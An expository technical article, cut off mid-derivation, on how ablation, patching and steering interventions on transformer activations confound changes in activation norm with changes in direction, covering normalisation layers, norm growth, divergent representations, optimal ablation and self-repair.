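# Separating norm effects from direction effects in causal interventions on neural network activations

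## What are the norm and the direction of an activation, and how does a transformer use each?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Between one layer and the next, the network holds a vector of a few thousand numbers for each token. This vector is the activation, or state, at that layer and token.

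Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes from the numbers inside it. Its main experimental tool is the causal intervention, in which a researcher overwrites all or part of an activation, runs the rest of the network, and compares the new output with the old. For example, if deleting a vector stops a model from refusing harmful requests, the vector probably played a role in refusal.

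An activation vector has a norm, which is its length, and a direction, and nearly every intervention in use changes both. Researchers usually want to learn about the direction, but the change in norm may have caused the change in output.

### The residual stream and the interventions on it

For an activation $h$ made of $d$ numbers, the norm is the Euclidean length $r = \|h\| = \sqrt{h_1^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$, and the direction is the unit vector $u = h/r$, so that $h = r\,u$. Since the norm is a single number, the direction has the remaining $d-1$ degrees of freedom. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) uses this split to compare ways of steering a model. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) introduces a transformer that carries the two parts separately.

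In a transformer $h$ is a running sum. Each layer contains an attention block, whose several heads move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position alone. Both add their output to the sum, and researchers call the sum the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one layer of the now standard "pre-norm" design as

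$$\hat h = h + \text{Attention}(N(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \hat h + \text{MLP}(N(\hat h)),$$

where $N$ is a normalisation layer. Every step therefore has the form $h + F(N(h))$, with $F$ standing for whichever component is at work.

Zero-ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, so the component adds nothing to the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues skip a whole layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, by zero-ablating the layer's attention and MLP together. Mean-ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input. Activation patching copies all or part of an activation from one run of the network into another.

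Steering changes activations along a chosen direction while the model generates text. It usually replaces an activation $h$ with $h' = h + \alpha s$, where $s$ is a unit vector the researcher associates with a concept and $\alpha$ is a strength the researcher picks. Aparin and Gaintseva obtain $s$ by subtracting the mean activation on negative examples from the mean on positive ones and rescaling the difference to length 1. Directional ablation, a related method, removes the part of the activation along $s$. Vu and Nguyen (2025) write it in *Angular Steering* as $h' = h - (h \cdot s)\,s$.

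### What a normalisation layer discards

Transformers use one of two normalisation layers:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \varepsilon}} \odot \gamma$$

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h) = \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)^2 + \varepsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the $d$ numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

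If we ignore $\varepsilon$, the RMSNorm denominator is $r/\sqrt d$, because the squares sum to $r^2$. The whole expression becomes $\sqrt d\; u \odot \gamma$, which doesn't depend on the norm, so multiplying $h$ by any positive number leaves the output unchanged. The same is true of LayerNorm, where the factor cancels after the mean is subtracted. *Layer Normalization* (2016), which introduced the method, lists this invariance to rescaling a single input among its properties. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) hypothesised that LayerNorm works because of the rescaling rather than the subtraction of the mean, and RMSNorm keeps only the rescaling. The division places every activation on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, and $\gamma$ then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Vu and Nguyen take this as a reason to treat direction as the core unit of representation.

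The constant $\varepsilon$ makes the invariance approximate. In LayerNorm, scaling the input by $c$ has the same effect as replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon/c^2$, so the invariance is exact only if $\varepsilon = 0$ (*Power law graph attention*, 2026). The error is negligible for most activations but can be visible at the very bottom of a network. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) reports that the start-of-text token in Mistral-7B enters the network with a norm of 0.14, which is a mean square of about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ over the model's 4,096 coordinates. An $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, the default in the RMSNorm code printed in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026), would shorten the normalised vector by about 9 per cent. At layer 0 the norm has reached 6, and the shortening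 is less than 0.01 per cent.

The division by a scale is also the only part of a normalisation layer that makes linear analysis difficult. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that the centring, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can be folded into the weights of neighbouring layers, but the division cannot. Some researchers therefore use frozen normalisation, which holds the scaling factors at their values from the unaltered run. When Heimersheim instead used one constant average scale in every layer of GPT2-small at once, the model broke beyond repair. When he disabled the layers a few at a time and kept training the model in between, its cross-entropy loss ended within about 0.05 of that of an equally fine-tuned ordinary model. The trained weights therefore rely on the division, but at least one small model can learn to work without it.

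The transformer normalises the final state $h_L$ one last time before computing the output. Csordás and colleagues write the logits, the scores that the network turns into next-token probabilities, as $N(h_L)\,W$, where $W$ is a fixed matrix. Doubling every number in $h_L$ therefore doesn't change the logits.

### Why the norm matters anyway

The norm $r$ still matters to a transformer because the normalisation layer works on a copy of $h$. The component computes its output $F$ from $N(h)$, and the network adds $F$ to the original $h$, whose length is intact. Two states that point the same way but differ in length therefore receive the same $F$, which turns the shorter one further.

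Take a state of norm 20 and an output of norm 5 at right angles to it. The sum points $\arctan(5/20) = 14$ degrees away from the old direction. Halve the state to norm 10. The component reads the same normalised vector and produces the same output, and the sum now points $\arctan(5/10) = 27$ degrees away. For an output of length $f$ at an angle $\varphi$ to the state, the turn $\theta$ satisfies

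$$\tan\theta = \frac{f \sin\varphi}{r + f\cos\varphi}$$

whenever the denominator is positive. An output parallel to the state turns nothing and only lengthens it.

The effect continues through the layers above. Scaling $h$ to $ch$ at one token makes the next state $ch + F = c\,(h + F/c)$. The next normalisation removes the outer $c$, so the next component reads the direction of $h + F/c$, and its own output is also effectively divided by $c$. Apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, halving a state is therefore equivalent to leaving it alone and doubling every output that later components add at that token. A pure change of norm can have an effect only if later components add to the state. Near the bottom of the network there are dozens of these additions. There are none after the last state, which is why rescaling it leaves the logits unchanged.

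Figliolia and Millidge regard this as a design flaw. A component in a pre-norm transformer does not receive the norm of the current token, so it can match the size of its output to the stream only on average over tokens, and a useful output may barely change a long state. Their first version multiplies each output by the current norm, $h_{\text{next}} = r\,(u + F(u))$ up to a constant, so that the new direction depends only on the old one. It was highly unstable in training because outputs tend to point along the stream, and the resulting increases in norm compound from layer to layer. Their final design removes the part of each output that is parallel to the stream. In ordinary transformers, which make neither change, the norm determines how far each later component can turn the state.

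### Norms grow with depth, and the first token is an outlier

The norm varies from place to place, which makes the effect harder to calibrate away. The stream is a running sum, so it tends to get longer as outputs are added. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that $L$ independent random outputs of length 1 add up to a vector of length about $\sqrt L$. Even an output at right angles to the stream lengthens it, and only an output that points partly against the stream can shorten it.

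In real networks, the norm of the residual stream often grows faster than $\sqrt L$. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI. That compounds to nearly a factor of five. At this rate, an output of length 5 that turns a state of norm 20 by 14 degrees at layer 5 would turn the state by only 3 degrees at layer 41. Part of the growth comes from the weights. When they fed random normalised vectors to the MLPs, the outputs still grew with depth from layer 30 to layer 43, at the same rate as the real outputs. Their favoured explanation was that a component cannot easily cancel old content whose scale is hidden from it, but can easily outweigh that content by writing new content that is slightly larger. In some models from the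 research group EleutherAI, the norm falls over part of the depth, and they suggested that these networks can predict the hidden scale well enough to subtract. The claim that components have no information about the norm therefore calls for caution, since the direction of a state may indicate its length.

Newer measurements show the same trend, but its size varies. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) finds that over five layers the mean norm grows 3.1-fold in GPT-J, 3.7-fold in Pythia and 8.8-fold in a Llama model. At each of those layers, the GPT-J and Pythia norms are 5 to 20 times the Llama norm, so a steering vector of fixed length has a different relative size in each model. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues find that the residual stream grows rapidly while the outputs added to it grow more slowly. The relative size of these outputs drops sharply near the middle of the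 network and recovers only in the last few layers.

The activation at the first position often has a much larger norm than those at later positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activation depends only on that token. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed that it did not vary across eight prompts with the same start-of-text token. In Llama-3.2-3B its norm rises from 1.1 at the embedding to 594 by layer 5 and stays there until at least layer 20, and in Mistral-7B it reaches 265. Both are around 14 times the norm at a typical later position. Adding an output of norm 5 would rotate an ordinary Llama activation, with a norm of about 42, by roughly 7 degrees, but the first token's activation by only half a degree. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds very large activations at the first position in nearly every model it tests, regardless of the token, and a similar mechanism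 at full stops and newlines. When Heimersheim replaced the scales in GPT2-small with constants, he had to give the first position its own constant.

These outliers seem to depend on normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium is close to ten times that of other tokens, and that the gap mostly disappears in a version of the model trained to work without LayerNorm. The same disparity can also arise because the other tokens' norms fall. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that in Gemma 7B all norms start high, then the later tokens' norms fall while the first token's stays high, and the later tokens' norms rise again near the end of the network.

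### Models that also normalise the output

Gemma 2 places a second normalisation after each component, so the update becomes $h + N(F(N(h)))$. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives this arrangement its name and compares it with the pre-norm design in models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. In the pre-norm models, the variance of the hidden states grew linearly with depth at the start of training and exponentially later on. In the Peri-LN models, each component adds a roughly constant amount of variance, so the growth stays close to linear. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves bounds on this growth for Peri-LN models and shows that pre-norm models have none.

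Growth slows but does not stop, because the stream is still a sum, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes. That report describes a further fix, which divides the running sum by the square root of the number of outputs in it. Output lengths can also still differ between layers, because the second normalisation has a learned $\gamma$ that can grow during training. The first-token outlier remains as well. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) records a first-token norm 11 times the usual at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B, and finds that removing the output normalisation from trained Gemma models collapses the stream.

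With this arrangement, doubling a component's raw output has no effect, because the second normalisation removes the factor. Zeroing a single attention head changes the direction of the block's output but hardly changes its length, because the network sums the heads before normalising. The dependence on $r$ remains, since an output of fixed length still turns a short state further than a long one. Gemma's norms also vary more from input to input than those of Llama or Qwen.

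### Norm, perturbation size and feature magnitude

Papers use "magnitude" and "size" for at least three different quantities. The norm is the length of the whole activation. The perturbation size is the length of the difference between the altered and original activations, $\|h' - h\|$. Feature magnitude is how strongly one feature, say "this text is in French", is present in the activation. If the feature has a unit direction $s$, the usual measure is the projection $h \cdot s$.

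An example shows how much they can differ. It applies four edits to a state of norm 20 whose projection on $s$ is 4. The last column is the projection divided by the norm, which equals the cosine of the angle between the state and $s$. Aparin and Gaintseva call this the angular concept score.

| Edit | Perturbation size | New norm | Turn | Projection on $s$ | Projection ÷ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
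| None | 0 | 20 | 0° | 4 | 0.20 |
| Multiply the state by 1.5 | 10 | 30 | 0° | 6 | 0.20 |
| Add $10s$ | 10 | 24.1 | 24° | 14 | 0.58 |
| Rotate towards $s$, norm held fixed | 10 | 20 | 29° | 13 | 0.65 |
| Delete the part along $s$ | 4 | 19.6 | 12° | 0 | 0 |

Three of the edits have the same perturbation size but very different effects. Multiplying by 1.5 is a radial perturbation, which changes only the norm. It raises the projection on every feature by half but does not affect the next component, because only the ratio in the last column matters after normalisation. The rotation is an angular perturbation, which moves the activation by half its own length but keeps the norm at 20. The ordinary steering edit combines the two, in proportions that depend on the state. Adding the same $10s$ to a state of norm 10 with the same starting cosine raises the ratio to 0.77 instead of 0.58.

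### The confound

Much of interpretability rests on the claim that features are directions. Aparin and Gaintseva, crediting Park and colleagues among others, state that directions in activation space correspond to concepts or behaviours, and that the projection onto such a direction scores how much of the concept is present. Vu and Nguyen add the common assumption that different features have nearly orthogonal directions, so one activation can carry many of them at once. On this view, an intervention should reveal what a particular direction does. Suppose a researcher zero-ablates an attention head, the model stops completing a pattern, and the researcher concludes that the head wrote the pattern's feature into the stream. The deletion will usually have changed the length of the state as well. If it shortened the state, every later component turned that token's state further than it would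 have in the ordinary run, and the remaining content reached those components rescaled. The pattern may have failed because of these changes, with the head's own content playing little part. Steering also usually changes the norm. Adding $\alpha s$ gives a squared norm of $r^2 + 2\alpha (h \cdot s) + \alpha^2$, which equals the old $r^2$ only when $\alpha$ is zero or $-2\,(h \cdot s)$. At any other strength, the norm changes along with the direction, so the researcher can't tell from the result alone which change caused it.

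## How do ablation and patching change the norm of an activation?

How much an ablation changes the norm depends on how the deleted vector lies relative to the rest of the state. Suppose an attention head or MLP has just added its output $c$ to the residual stream, so that the state is $h = g + c$, where $g$ is everything else in the sum. Zero-ablation leaves only $g$, and

$$\|g\| = \|h - c\| = \sqrt{\|h\|^2 - 2\,h \cdot c + \|c\|^2}.$$

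Deleting a component $c$ from a state $h$ reduces the state's norm if the cosine between them is above $\|c\|/(2\|h\|)$, and increases it if the cosine is below. For a state of norm 20 and a component of norm 6, the threshold is 0.15. At a cosine of 0.5, deleting the component reduces the norm to 17.8. At a cosine of 0, deletion raises the norm to 20.9, because the component points slightly against the rest of the state, $g = h - c$, and had been cancelling part of it. Norms usually grow with depth, so most outputs added to the residual stream probably lengthen it, and deleting one usually shortens it.

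### Means and resampled outputs

Mean-ablation replaces $c$ with the component's average output $m$. The norm of $m$ is at most the average norm of the outputs, and equals it only if all the outputs point the same way. If a component's outputs all have norm 6 and the cosine between two of them averages 0.25, their mean has norm $6\sqrt{0.25} = 3$. Mean-ablation therefore usually shrinks the component too, though not to zero.

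Resample ablation inserts an output $c'$ of typical length. But the network computed $c'$ for a different text, so its alignment with $g$ is no better than that of an arbitrary output. If $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over inputs, the average squared norms are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unaltered:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[g \cdot c] + \mathbb{E}\|c\|^2\\
\text{resampled:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[g]\cdot m + \mathbb{E}\|c\|^2\\
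\text{mean-ablated:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[g]\cdot m + \|m\|^2\\
\text{zero-ablated:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\|g\|^2
\end{aligned}$$

By this measure, mean-ablation never leaves the state longer than resampling would. Resampling restores the ordinary norm only if $\mathbb{E}[g \cdot c]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[g]\cdot m$. If a component reinforces what the stream already contains for that particular text, $\mathbb{E}[g \cdot c]$ is larger than $\mathbb{E}[g]\cdot m$ and resampling shortens the state, whereas resampling a component that cancels such content lengthens it.

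The table continues the example with a cosine of 0.5. Both replacements are orthogonal to $g$, and each has an inner product of 9 with the deleted output, which is the average for outputs of norm 6 whose mean has norm 3.

| Replacement for the output | New norm | Perturbation size | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 17.8 | 6.0 | 17° |
| Mean output, norm 3 | 18.0 | 5.2 | 15° |
| Output on another input, norm 6 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 22° |

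Resampling preserves the state's norm best, but it also moves the state furthest and changes its direction most. Its average squared perturbation is always twice that of mean-ablation (here 54 versus 27), because the original and resampled outputs both vary, independently of each other.

Some methods add noise instead, which increases the activation's norm. In causal tracing, a technique for finding where a model stores facts, Meng and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the words that name a subject. The noise has three times the embeddings' standard deviation in each coordinate. If the average embedding is small compared with the spread, the noise multiplies the typical norm by about $\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 3.2$.

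### Ablating most of a network

The differences are larger when a researcher ablates many components at once. A circuit is a subset of components thought to carry out a task, and one way to test it is to ablate everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) surveys seven earlier studies. Four of them ablated everything outside the circuit, and no two of the seven used the same method.

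If a state of norm 20 is the sum of 100 orthogonal outputs, each of norm 2, a circuit that keeps ten of them has a state of norm $2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$ under zero-ablation. Mean-ablation gives $\sqrt{40 + 90} \approx 11.4$ if the mean outputs are also orthogonal and have half the norm of the original outputs. Resampling gives 20. The retained components write into a state with about a third of its usual norm under zero-ablation, and with its usual norm under resampling. Real outputs are not all orthogonal, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two tests of the same circuit could give different results simply because they change the norm by different amounts.

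Some circuit tests ablate edges instead of whole components. Miller and colleagues explain that an edge ablation replaces a component's output only in the input to one later component. This changes the norm of the copy of the residual stream that the later component reads, but not the norm of the stream itself. Normalisation then rescales everything left in that copy.

### Removing a direction and copying an activation

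Directional ablation always shortens the state, unless the state has no part along the direction. Let $\kappa$ be the cosine between $h$ and the unit vector $s$. The deleted part has length $r|\kappa|$ and is at right angles to what remains, so the new norm is

$$\|h - (h\cdot s)\,s\| = r\sqrt{1 - \kappa^2}.$$

The loss of norm is small for most single directions, at 2 per cent when $\kappa = 0.2$ and 13 per cent when $\kappa = 0.5$. For several orthogonal directions, $\kappa^2$ becomes the sum of their squared cosines. A variant in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) subtracts the average activation $\mu$ before removing the direction and adds it back afterwards. The resulting state has a projection of $\mu \cdot s$ and a norm of $\sqrt{r^2(1-\kappa^2) + (\mu\cdot s)^2}$. This variant can lengthen a state whose projection was smaller than average.

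Activation patching that copies a whole state also copies its norm. When patching copies only the part in a subspace, the new squared norm is the squared length of the source's part inside the subspace plus that of the target's part outside it. This can change the norm even when the source and target have the same norm. For example, if both have norm 20, and their parts inside the subspace have lengths 12 and 4 respectively, the patched state has norm $\sqrt{144 + 384} = 23.0$. Patching in the opposite direction gives $\sqrt{16 + 256} = 16.5$.

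Copying whole states between positions or layers can change the norm much more. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first token's state has about 14 times the norm of a typical later one, so if it were copied to a later position, subsequent outputs would barely change its direction. In GPT2-XL, the norm grows by 4.5 per cent per layer, so a state copied ten layers up has about 64 per cent of the usual norm at that layer.

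### Leaving the natural range without changing the norm

An intervention can also produce a state that is off-distribution in other ways. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent and prove that coordinate patching, a common method, can create them. Coordinate patching copies some coordinates from a source activation and keeps the others from the target. Suppose that the natural states of one class fill a disc with centre $z$ and radius $\rho$. Let the source be $z + u$ and the target $z + v$. Copying the first coordinate produces $z + (u_1, v_2)$, which is $\sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}$ from the centre. If $u = (\rho, 0)$ and $v = (0, \rho)$, the source and target are both on the edge of the disc, but the patched state is $\sqrt2\,\rho$ from the centre, about 41 per cent further out than the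 edge.

More generally, they prove that the only convex regions that no coordinate patch can leave are boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Patching can reach any corner of the smallest such box around a region by starting from one natural state and copying in the right coordinates one at a time. A region that no patch can leave must therefore contain the corners and, by the same argument, every other point in the box.

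The factor of $\sqrt2$ is a worst case. If states are spread evenly over the disc, only about one random patch in ten produces a state outside it. In many dimensions the excess can be tiny. For random points on the surface of a ball in 4,096 dimensions, copying half of the coordinates typically changes the distance from the centre by less than 1 per cent. Real activations are not evenly spread over a ball, so the theorem shows that divergence is possible, but its size has to be measured.

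The distance in this proof is from the centre of the class, while the norm is the distance from zero, so a patch can change that distance without changing the norm. For example, if the natural states are $(12, 16)$ and $(-12, -16)$, copying the first coordinate of the second into the first gives $(-12, 16)$. Its norm is still 20, but its coordinates have opposite signs, which never happens in a natural state.

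Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence between altered and natural activations in Llama models for three methods. The first adds the difference between the mean activations under two conditions. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features. The third is Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search, which learns a change of coordinates that gives each variable in a hypothesis its own subspace and then patches that subspace. They measured divergence by earth mover's distance, the average distance one set of points must move to coincide with another. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations. Earth mover's distance combines differences in norm and direction, so we can't tell from this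 result how much of the divergence was a change in norm. Grant and colleagues don't claim that the divergence invalidates the methods.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence has no effect on the output. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to the input leaves the result unchanged. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all the remaining layers together and call a divergence harmless if it leaves the output the same for every state in the set under study. In their example, a subspace affects the output only through the signs of its coordinates. Patching in a different value with the same signs may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Rescaling the last state before the final normalisation is harmless in a similar sense, even if the new norm is far from natural.

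Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A divergence that leaves the final output unchanged may still alter the activations in intermediate layers, which matters if the claim is about those layers. A researcher may even want to add a divergence, to check that a supposedly irrelevant subspace is irrelevant.

The pernicious cases activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. Their toy example has three ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The network assigns a state to class A if their outputs add up to more than zero. Two natural states are in class A and two are in class B. Adding the difference between the class means moves both B states into class A, so the intervention appears to succeed, but one of the moved states activates only the third unit, which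 is inactive on all four natural states.

Checking only the norms in this example would not have revealed the problem. The natural states have norms of 1 and 1.41, and both patched states have a norm of 1.32, which is within that range. Only one of the patched states activates the hidden unit, and it does so because of its position, not its norm.

Grant and colleagues also move the patched states to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A states. The switch to class A then disappears, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. The test is weaker than it seems, because both patched states land on the midpoint of the two class-A states, where the three units are also silent. The network therefore does not assign class A's own average to class A. An average of natural states may not behave like a natural state, which is also a problem for mean-ablation.

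A divergence may also have an effect only in some contexts. In an extension of the toy example, a patched state switches from its intended class to a third class when a separate context value exceeds 0.75, whereas natural states switch only above 1.25. A test at a context value of 0.5 would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting divergence and testing interventions in varied contexts, although nobody can test every context.

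### Training interventions to stay close to natural states

Their remedy applies to interventions that contain something to train, such as the change of coordinates in distributed alignment search. The counterfactual latent loss compares the patched state $\hat h$ with a target $h_{CL}$, the average of natural states that have the variable values the patch is supposed to produce:

$$\mathcal L_{CL} = \tfrac12\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{CL}\|}.$$

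The first term penalises errors in both norm and direction, while the second depends only on direction. A target that averages several natural states usually has a smaller norm than they do, for the same reason that a component's mean output has a small norm. With such a target, the first term favours patched states whose norm is slightly too small.

Grant and colleagues added this loss to Boundless DAS on a model with 7 billion parameters. At small weights, it reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. They also tested a version that applies only to the subspaces under study, using artificial data with ten classes. Training on the intervention's behaviour alone gave a distance of 0.032 along the two relevant dimensions, while training on the new loss alone gave 0.007. Both gave accuracy above 99 per cent, but the new loss did better when they transferred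 the learned coordinates to classes outside the training set. Over 30 training runs, divergence explained 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on new classes.

This evidence for better transfer comes only from small artificial tasks. The loss also reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful. The loss also can't repair a zero-ablation, because zero-ablation has no parameters to train.

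### Which value should replace a component?

The usual objection to zero-ablation is that zero is arbitrary, and Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for a component's output. Miller and colleagues prefer to replace the output with a mean or resampled output, which keeps the model closer to its ordinary activations. These replacements remove only what varies across the dataset and keep what is constant, such as general processing of grammar. Zero-ablation also removes the constant part and its contribution to the norm.

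However, zero can be the better choice. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated growing numbers of feature maps in convolutional networks that classify small images. Setting a map to zero did significantly less damage than setting it to its mean. This is probably because the networks use ReLU units, for which zero is an ordinary value that represents the absence of a feature. Setting a map to a positive mean represents its feature as partly present in every image. An attention head has no such natural off state. These convolutional networks also used batch normalisation, which at test time divides by stored averages instead of the current activation's own scale, so changing the norm has different effects there than in a transformer.

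Li and Janson propose to settle the matter by optimisation. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model processes the text as if it were another text, or in a way that no real text would produce. To measure a component's importance, they want the first without the second. Optimal ablation therefore replaces the output with the constant

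$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the ordinary model's output, $M_a(x)$ its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal L$ the loss between them. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average. A random replacement amounts to an average over constants, and each constant does at least as much damage as the best one. In practice they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

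They tested optimal ablation on GPT-2-small with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model must name John as the recipient. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero-ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean-ablation. They attribute most of the effect measured by the older methods to spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components also agreed best with the ranking from a hand-designed control, which takes each component's output from a copy of the sentence with other names. The rank correlation was 0.91, against 0.59 for zero-ablation and 0.83 for both mean-ablation and resampling.

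The order of the damage matches the size of the perturbation better than the norm of the resulting state. Resampling did more damage than mean-ablation, even though it leaves a state with a larger norm on average. Resampling always moves the state further than mean-ablation does, and zero-ablation moves it furthest if a component's outputs are similar across inputs, which may well be the case for sentences built from a few templates. However, the false content of a resampled output could explain the order equally well.

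Using the best constant also lowered the loss of whole circuits. With 1,000 edges retained, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62 per cent less loss than the best under mean-ablation and 88 per cent less than the best under resampling. In causal tracing on GPT2-XL, Li and Janson replaced the noisy embeddings with an optimised constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 then recovered 43 per cent of the correct answer's probability, up from 20 per cent, while restoring five-layer windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 per cent, down from 7.0 per cent. The experiment therefore identifies fewer layers as important when the replacement is less disruptive.

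However, optimal ablation doesn't separate norm from direction. It optimises the length and direction of $a^*$ together, so the resulting constant may perform well because it conveys little false information or because it restores a convenient norm. A single constant also can't restore the right norm for every input, and any damage that remains because of this is counted as deletion. Li and Janson also note that the optimised constant may bring out a mechanism that the model doesn't ordinarily use for the task, although they consider this unlikely for complex tasks.

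Li and Janson also disagree with the aim of keeping internal states on-distribution. The values of components in one network almost determine each other, so changing one of them nearly always produces a combination that never occurs naturally. Many such combinations are harmless, while a natural value can still cause errors in the rest of the network if it comes from another input. Grant and colleagues take a similar view, that harm depends on more than divergence, but their remedy is to minimise the distance from natural states, whereas Li and Janson minimise the damage to the output.

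The choice of replacement value matters little for some conclusions. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, then deleted them by both zero- and mean-ablation. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Under both, deleting a task's own circuit hurt the task only slightly more than deleting another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 points under zero-ablation and 1.6 under mean-ablation for circuits from one extraction method, and 5.4 and 6.9 points for those from the other. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, by 27 to 29 points under zero-ablation and 31 to 36 under mean-ablation. However, in the two Llama models, the neuron circuits from one extraction method had lower importance scores under mean-ablation (0.39 and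 0.36) than under zero-ablation (0.48 and 0.49).

This agreement between zero- and mean-ablation is good evidence that the conclusions don't depend on the arbitrary choice of zero. It is weaker evidence against a norm effect, because both methods usually shorten the state, so any effect of the shortening would appear in both results.

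## How can a change of norm be mistaken for the loss of a component's content?

Deleting a component usually reduces the norm of the state. The last normalisation layer then divides by a smaller number, so everything that remains counts for more in the output. This can hide part of the damage. It can even make a useful component look harmful, if the gain from the smaller divisor exceeds the loss of the component's own contribution.

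### Direct effect and self-repair

Let $h$ be the final state, $S$ the number by which the last normalisation layer divides it, and $w$ the weights that turn the normalised state into the logit of the correct next token. If we absorb the centring and the learned vector $\gamma$ into $w$, and leave out a constant, then

$$\text{logit} = \frac{h \cdot w}{S}.$$

Since $h$ is the sum of all the components' outputs, the logit is also a sum. A component's direct effect is the amount $c \cdot w / S$ that its output $c$ adds to the logit. This excludes any effect the output has through later components.

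Ablating a layer can lower the logit of a model's preferred token by less than the layer's direct effect, even though the ablation also removes an input to later components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this for most prompts and layers they tested in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than before.

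Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this self-repair and define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

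Researchers have also looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of factual prompts, ablating single heads instead of whole layers. In Pythia-1B, they resample-ablated each head in turn over a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training data. Ablating many of the heads in later layers hurt the model's predictions less than the heads' direct effects would suggest, and the same was true in GPT-2 and Llama models. The amount of repair varied so much from token to token that no fixed percentage described it, even for a single head.

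Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer read the same state, so the last MLP doesn't receive the last heads' output. Only the final normalisation layer comes after these heads, so no later head or MLP could have compensated for their ablation.

### How normalisation changes the remaining logits

Suppose an ablation changes a last-layer head's output by $\Delta$, and the scaling factor changes from $S$ to $S'$ as a result. The new logit is

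$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(h + \Delta)\cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{h \cdot w}{S} + \frac{\Delta \cdot w}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}).$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ uses the original scaling factor $S$. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

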